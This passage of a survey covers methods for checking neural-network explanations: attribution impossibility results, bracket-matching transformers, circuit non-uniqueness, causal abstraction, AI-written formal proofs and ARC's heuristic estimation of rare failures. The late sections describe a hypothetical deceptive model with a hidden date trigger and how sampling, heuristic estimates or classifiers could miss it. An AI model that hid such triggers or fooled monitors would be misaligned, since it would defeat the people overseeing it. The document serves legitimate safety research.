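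The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose its current value is 0 and the baseline is a single example with the value 5. By completeness, the feature's score must be $f(0)-f(5)$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, let one model have $f(x)=x$ and another have $f(x)=-x$. Beyond 1, let both curves bend to reach −3 at $x=5$. Both models give the feature a score of 3, yet a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. A loan applicant therefore couldn't use the score to decide whether to raise or lower the feature.

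The theorem extends this to any pair of local behaviours. It assumes that the baseline includes examples outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of models is flexible enough to change behaviour in this way, as ReLU networks are. Under those assumptions, no rule based on the scores can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. The plain gradient avoids this problem if the neighbourhood is small enough.

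A guarantee has to hold for the worst model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical ones. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and checked whether users could tell from the scores which way to change a feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model many times.

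*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result from a single premise, that equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders. If that premise holds, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The central argument takes four lines, and Lean has checked it. Because the proof is so short, nearly all the doubt is about whether the premise holds for a given problem.

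### Whether the experiment or the theorems changed practice

The experiment had more influence on later work. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its maps passed the randomisation test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches that every explanation method should pass the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new architecture. In its history of these methods, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) credits Adebayo and colleagues with a fresh perspective on how to evaluate them.

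One likely reason is that anyone can run the test on any method, whereas each theorem covers only particular rules for passing scores backwards. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticizes the theories for describing known failures without being able to predict new ones. This criticism is a little unfair to Sixt and colleagues, whose theory correctly predicted that the altered DeepLIFT would fail. The theorems also identified a cause of the failures, which helps designers avoid them.

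The response to the impossibility theorems is harder to trace. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains each known failure as the result of using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. It proposes a checklist of choices that authors should report, such as the baseline, and still covers SHAP and integrated gradients.

### Attention patterns in bracket-matching transformers

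A researcher who inspects one part of a network at a time can be misled. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this problem in transformers that predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, such as "[()]". People usually solve this task with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top is always the next one to close. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attended to the last unmatched opening bracket, and took this as a sign that transformers imitate a stack.

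Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task perfectly without any such pattern. Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). Under some technical conditions, the second layer can make the best possible predictions for strings of every length if and only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in its attention output.

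To see why cancellation is necessary, let $v$ be the attention output for some string, and suppose that inserting a matched pair adds a vector $u$. With $\beta$ copies of the pair, layer normalisation turns the output into

$$\frac{v+\beta u}{\|v+\beta u\|},$$

which approaches $u/\|u\|$ as $\beta$ grows. The information in $v$ about which bracket is still open disappears, although inserting matched pairs does not change which bracket has to close next. The network would eventually make mistakes, so $u$ has to be zero.

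Cancellation leaves the attention pattern largely unconstrained, so a head can even attend equally to every earlier symbol. For the string "[()", suppose the head copies a vector $a$ for "[" at depth 1, $b$ for "(" at depth 2 and $-b$ for the matching ")". The sum is $a+b-b=a$, apart from a fixed contribution from a start symbol. This leaves only the vector for the unmatched "[", which the MLP can use to predict "]" as the correct closing bracket. The network does something equivalent to keeping a stack, but a plot of its attention would look uniform.

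A second theorem considers any two transformers of moderate size and a much larger one with random weights. With high probability, the large network can be made to closely approximate either small one by setting some of its weights to zero, while keeping any one chosen matrix identical in both versions. A researcher who looked only at that matrix could not tell the two versions apart. The theorem does not undermine the analysis of copying heads in the one-layer model, because Elhage and colleagues multiplied together all the matrices on the path from a token to the logits.

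### What training produced on the bracket task

These proofs show only that misleading networks exist. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested at most four deep. All reached at least 97% accuracy. They then compared the attention patterns of networks with 40 different random initialisations. On one test string, the average squared distance between two patterns was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most of the patterns did not look like a stack.

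However, when the researchers fixed the first layer so that it output only type and depth, as the theorem assumes, the average distance fell to 0.24 for one choice of embedding. In that setup, training consistently found nearly the same pattern, although the theorem allows many. Other embeddings and learning rates gave different patterns even with the first layer fixed. The patterns varied most in ordinary transformers, where the theorem does not directly apply.

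Wen and colleagues also proved a version of the cancellation theorem for networks that are only nearly optimal, but the permitted loss shrinks exponentially with the length of the strings. For two bracket types, a maximum depth of four and equal chances of opening and closing, the shortest strings that the theorem covers have 33 symbols. The permitted loss for these strings is at most $(1/16)^{33}$, or about $10^{-40}$, which is far smaller than ordinary rounding errors.

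The better evidence that cancellation matters in trained networks comes from a prediction that Wen and colleagues tested. If matched pairs should cancel, then penalising a network for changing its predictions when matched pairs are placed in front of a string should help it handle long strings. The penalty did improve performance on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so this theorem about the limits of a method also led to a better training procedure.

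### Counting the explanations that pass a test

Wen and colleagues do not see their results as an objection to work that analyses a complete circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether complete explanations are unique. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data can determine its value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests.

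They trained networks small enough for a computer to examine every candidate explanation. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit that gives the right answers by itself and then interpret its neurons. The second is to propose an algorithm and then look for neurons whose activations match its steps.

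With the first strategy, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and they had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. One neuron can have several interpretations because a researcher must decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. It computes "a or b" if the dividing line is between 0 and 1, and "a and b" if the line is between 1 and 2.

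With the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, at a total of 159 places in the network. A match counted as perfect only if, whenever the researchers replaced the activations assigned to a step with those from another input, the network gave the answer that the algorithm would give after the same change.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Some of the alternatives may differ by only one connection, so these totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations. But the search left out the larger circuits, which makes the totals for the first strategy too low.

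Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. This gives some hope that larger models, which do many things with the same weights, are less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate the circuits of a large network, but they tested one somewhat larger than these, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

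### Whether better tests would single out one explanation

Preferring the smallest circuit may still leave more than one candidate, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. Two components, A and B, each copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone reproduces the output. Both circuits are therefore minimal, and a certificate of minimality like those of Hadad and colleagues could not decide between them.

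Further interventions can distinguish between these circuits. Suppose $X$ is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0. The full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit that contains only B in the same way. The remaining circuit contains both components and correctly describes this network. Non-uniqueness is therefore partly a result of weak tests, and stronger tests can reduce it.

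Several papers have looked for the problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were functionally interchangeable, so the ambiguity is fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that such studies typically report, in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

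*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the model (a hundred connections already have about $10^{30}$ subsets) that some very different ones must produce almost the same logits. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these circuits also give the same prediction. Because the proof relies on counting, it does not show that the alternatives would make sense to a person or remain faithful under further interventions.

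### Causal abstraction

Méloux and colleagues' second strategy is a simple form of *causal abstraction*, the most developed attempt to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a network that takes four numbers and outputs whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each statement. The first variable corresponds to a pair of neurons in the network that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which are both zero exactly when the first two numbers are equal.

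To test the correspondence, run the network on (3, 3, 5, 5), where both statements are true. Then replace the activations of those two neurons with the ones from (3, 7, 1, 1), which are 0 and 4. In the algorithm, the same change makes the first statement false and the second remains true, so the answer should change from yes to no. If the network's answer also changes, it passes this test. In general, let $\tau$ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention $i$ on the network $\mathcal L$ into one on the algorithm $\mathcal H$. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

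$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention considered. Whether one intervenes on the network and then translates, or translates and then intervenes on the algorithm, the result is the same.

Real networks rarely represent each variable in its own neurons, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share that match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The map is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require that.

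### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, an alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
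- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The first four assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

The map works much like a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable. Because each input produces different activations, the map can assign to each input the value the algorithm gives that variable, plus a second coordinate for everything else. A swap combines the variable from one input with the second coordinate from another. Usually no real input has that combination, so the map can be built to convert it into unused activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The perfect agreement between the network and the algorithm therefore comes from how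 the map was built.

A map might exist and still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On the task with two equalities, rotations matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers of a small network and much less well in the third. Flexible nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be in particular layers. The nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. No type of map got much above 50% on an algorithm that first copied the first input and then did everything else in a single step. The researchers attribute this to a map that was too small.

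They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then chooses between them. With nonlinear maps, it matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

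### Restricting the map

The standard reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Rotations cannot act as a lookup table, and in the 410-million-parameter model their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement during training. A test that a random network fails and a trained one passes provides some information.

The justification for the restriction is less clear. If the network represents features as directions, a researcher should need only a rotation to find them. The architecture provides another reason, since each layer begins by multiplying its input by matrices and can most easily use information that is available linearly. But several studies have found nonlinearly encoded information, and Hewitt's steering vectors are another reason not to assume that directions behave simply. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis in their experiment but admit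 that they cannot formally justify this. They advise using linear maps when there is an independent reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to say which physical systems perform a computation. Early definitions required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and according to Geiger and colleagues, a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too permissive. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction. The language-model experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this advice. Their nonlinear map, trained on one set of names, had low accuracy on another set, as a lookup table would.

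Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another direction controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". A rotation can create a coordinate halfway between the two. The activations are (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". Swapping the diagonal coordinate from the second sentence into the first adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are". The experiment therefore suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb, even though the gender neuron does not affect the output.

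Running the unaltered model on ordinary text would show that this claim is false, because the model writes "is" after both sentences, but the interventions alone would not show this. In real models, the researchers found such features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

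### From constructions to practice

A worst-case construction shows that the evidence does not imply the claim, not that training produces misleading networks. Anyone who relies on that evidence therefore needs a further reason to think that trained networks avoid the bad cases. Sometimes they do, as the transformers with a fixed first layer did for one embedding. The evidence that others do not comes from experiments, such as those on ordinary bracket-matching transformers and on SHAP scores for trained classifiers. The theorems also show that collecting more of the same evidence will not help, since no number of attention plots can distinguish two networks with identical attention.

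Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations may not need to be unique, as long as each one lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Defenders of distributed alignment search made a similar argument when critics found that the method could activate normally dormant pathways. The argument is weaker when the goal is to learn which components produced an answer, or when the explanations make different predictions about new inputs.

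Mechanistic interpretability researchers have not yet adopted any routine check as widely as image researchers adopted the randomisation test. The clearest change is in what later papers study. *Explanation Multiplicity* starts from the non-uniqueness shown by Méloux and colleagues and measures what it would cost a company required to file an explanation with a regulator. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) separates the claim that a network agrees with an algorithm under interventions from the claim that a particular part of the network represents a particular variable. Earlier work often made both claims together, but even exact agreement under interventions does not establish what a particular part represents.

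## Cheaper proofs and weaker substitutes

Proof can become an ordinary standard of evidence for large networks only if it is practical to state the theorem, find a proof and check it. AI has recently made proofs much easier to find. This helps less with neural networks than with ordinary software, because it is harder to say exactly what a network should do, and because even the shortest proof about a network may be too long to check.

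### Finding a proof

Verifying a program used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also worked on the Max-of-K proofs, are among the paper's co-authors.

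The researchers started from 239 fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a theorem about every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems guarantee that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

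The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. De Millo and colleagues had doubted that anyone would scrutinise even a 20,000-line verification, but nobody has to read these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small checker rejects every invalid proof.

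Mathematicians have benefited too. GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems about attention heads and parity. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

### Stating the theorem

The 123 libraries were convenient targets because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and existing tests showed what to prove. A more ambitious theorem needs a written specification. Zlib, a compression library, had one, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version follows the published standard.

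Python has no such document, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, does. For *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) therefore had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean and compare each copy with the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. They have accepted 4,071 functions so far, about 16% of the code that needs checking.

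People still do part of this work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof without help, but a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Users have to trust the specifications and the rules for how the processor behaves, which together run to about 26,000 lines. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce.

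A specification can also leave out something important. Programmers never write down many of the rules their software should follow, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs that break these implicit rules as harder than usual to discover. Other flaws are in the software that verified code runs on. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime.

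Language models are much harder to specify. The requirement that a program never crash has no useful counterpart for a network, which gives every token a probability whatever the input. Researchers would like to prove that a model never gives a catastrophic answer, but they have no formal definition of one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, suggests using a second AI system to classify the answers. The theorem would then be precise, but it would be about the classifier's outputs, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the classifier. Mechanistic claims are no easier to state, as the competing definitions of a copying head showed.

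### Why a short proof may not exist

The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover them all because programmers usually write code so that there is a reason it is safe. For example, if a loop always stops at the end of the data, one argument about the loop covers data of every length. Training may not produce a network with any such reason. The network may work only because thousands of small influences happen not to add up to an error.

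Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 over its nearest rival. Another 1,000 components each raise or lower this lead by 0.01, depending on the input. In the worst case they all lower it, by 10 in total. If the signs are random, the total is typically about $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.3$, too small to erase the lead. A proof that uses only the sizes of the terms must allow for a drop of 10, so it can't show that the right answer stays ahead. The same problem made some of the Max-of-K bounds vacuous.

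A proof that used more information about the network could succeed. If 900 of the terms always cancelled in pairs, the other 100 could add up to at most 1, and no input could change the answer. But if the signs follow no pattern, there may be no proof much shorter than trying every input, in which case an AI prover couldn't find one however long it searched.

ARC supported the work of Gross and colleagues but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks were "unworkable as a long-term goal". It considers proof too strict because a proof has to bound every interaction between parts of the network, even those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose one neuron detects curves and passes the result to a later curve detector. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, a researcher would have to show that no "anti-curve detector" elsewhere cancels the signal.

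ARC adds that mathematicians often find it hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of no pattern that would favour any digit, but in 2024 ARC considered a proof out of reach.

Gross was less pessimistic. He told Filan that he had not yet found any fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but the remedies he described involve changing the network. One is to fine-tune it to shrink the useless noise. This doesn't work for noise that comes from circuits doing something useful elsewhere. For instance, many random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the features they represent barely interfere with each other. Proving this for 100,000 directions would mean comparing about 5 billion pairs. Gross said that a faster method would require either solving open problems in computer science or choosing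 the directions systematically instead of at random.

### Presuming independence

ARC's alternative is the *heuristic argument*, which produces a best estimate instead of a guarantee. It treats quantities as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them, and researchers revise the estimate when they find more structure. For the 1,000 small terms, it would treat the signs as independent coin flips, which puts the chance that the terms overturn a lead of 2 at less than 1 in 100 million.

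Two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ show how a revision works. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, each neuron's output has a variance of about 0.34. If we presume the outputs are independent, we estimate the variance of their sum as 0.68. But one neuron is always off when the other is on, so their covariance is −0.16. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the revised estimate is 0.36, the correct value.

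ARC also proposes grading these explanations by *surprise accounting*, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

- With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. It takes 1 bit to point this out, and about 106 bits of surprise remain.
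- The bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, so the last gate always receives at least one TRUE. This explanation takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

The last explanation is also a proof, although ARC does not expect the best explanation to be a proof in general. Surprise accounting is similar to the measure used for compact proofs, but it measures its counterparts of proof length and tightness in the same unit.

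If an explanation of a network is incomplete, a compact proof based on it may give a weaker bound, but the bound is still valid. A heuristic estimate based on the same explanation can be too high or too low, so it can make the network look safer than it is.

ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations either. An explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard to read, and an algorithm would use it to produce estimates. A successful heuristic argument might therefore do little to confirm or refute an informal claim about what a particular head or neuron does.

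### Results on small and untrained networks

While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic argument for a Max-of-K network. The argument roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

ARC has since adopted a more general goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure. If 100 random inputs all give an output of 1, but the known structure suggests an average of 0, a sampling method would estimate the average as 1.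 A mechanistic method may adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because nothing in the known structure implies that the others behave the same way.

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) presents the principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, but it is not yet fully formal because ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic".

*Competing with sampling* describes ARC's progress during 2025. ARC first solved a geometric problem, estimating the fraction of a high-dimensional sphere that lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set. Each plane cuts the sphere in half, so presuming independence gives a quarter for two planes. But if the directions that define the chosen sides are 60° apart, the correct answer is a third, so a good method has to account for the angles. ARC's method does this by adding one plane at a time and approximating the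 result with a polynomial.

ARC next studied MLPs with random weights. Its method never runs the network. It tracks means, variances, covariances and similar statistics for groups of more than two neurons from layer to layer, much as in the example with two ReLU neurons. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that for wide networks this method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

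These networks are untrained, and in the same post ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. One reason is that the method ignores more complicated statistics, which are small in a wide random network but may not be small for other weights. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. *Returning to ARC*, by its executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

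### When the presumption is false

Two quantities that look independent on ordinary inputs may be linked on the few inputs where the network fails. Suppose that on 1 input in 10 million, an unusual feature makes 60% of the 1,000 small terms count against the right answer. The terms lower the right answer's lead by about $1000\times(0.6-0.4)\times0.01=2$, so roughly half of these inputs produce an error. The overall error rate is then about 1 in 20 million, although the heuristic argument's estimate was below 1 in 100 million.

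The mistake can be much larger. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Researchers could estimate this from about 3 million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$. But if a single trigger causes all three conditions, the probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. A deceptive model could have such a trigger. Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

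To address this, ARC proposes searching thoroughly for structure before relying on the estimate. In its example, an understanding of the model justifies treating the three conditions as independent. ARC also proposes building the explanation during training, so that whatever process creates a hidden trigger also leaves a record in the explanation. The plan is reasonable, but ARC has not yet demonstrated it on a network with all its layers trained. Until it does, an estimate may be low only because nobody has found the trigger.

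### Random sampling

Random sampling requires no knowledge of the network's structure. If a network fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% when $p$ is greater than about $3/n$. Three million trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the network fails on fewer than about one input in a million. The number of trials needed does not depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs are possible.

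A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a system that answers a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The guarantee also covers only the distribution from which the researchers drew their inputs. If none of the test inputs suggests that the year is 2032, even a billion of them would not reveal that Hilton's model is deceptive.

Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare failures either. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000,000, an estimate from 10,000 samples typically has an error of about 1 in 100,000. An algorithm that always returned zero would have a smaller error but be useless as a warning. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes this point about extremely rare events in general. ARC hopes its methods will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit.

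Researchers can also use *importance sampling*, which draws more of the inputs that seem likely to cause a failure, then corrects for oversampling them. In his thesis, Gabriel Wu compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small networks. Simplified heuristic methods did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. It still depends on knowing which kinds of inputs might cause a failure, so it could miss a trigger that is unlike any input the search tries.

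### One claim under each standard

In the example with 1,000 small terms, the mechanistic claim is that the circuit determines the answer and the other components never change it. The evidence supports different versions of this claim.

| Evidence | What a researcher may conclude | What could make the conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from the sizes of the terms | Nothing, because the terms could add up to 10 | Not applicable |
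| Proof that 900 terms cancel in pairs | The other components never overturn the answer | An invalid step, or a difference between the real network and the one in the theorem |
| Heuristic argument | The other components probably overturn the answer on fewer than 1 in 100 million inputs | Undiscovered structure that aligns the signs |
| 3 million random inputs without a failure | With 95% confidence, they overturn it on fewer than 1 in a million inputs | An unlucky sample, or use on different kinds of input |

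With the unusual feature that affects 1 input in 10 million, the heuristic conclusion is false. The sampling conclusion is true, but the sample has only about a 14% chance of containing a failure. The first proof remains inconclusive, and the second is impossible because the terms no longer cancel as it requires.

Researchers can also combine these methods. In reply to a reader, ARC suggested using sampling to establish that a failure is rare, finding the explanation that makes this least surprising, and then working out what that explanation implies about untested inputs. In the logic gate example, random tests might show only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time. The best explanation is probably still that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other, which proves that the output is always TRUE.
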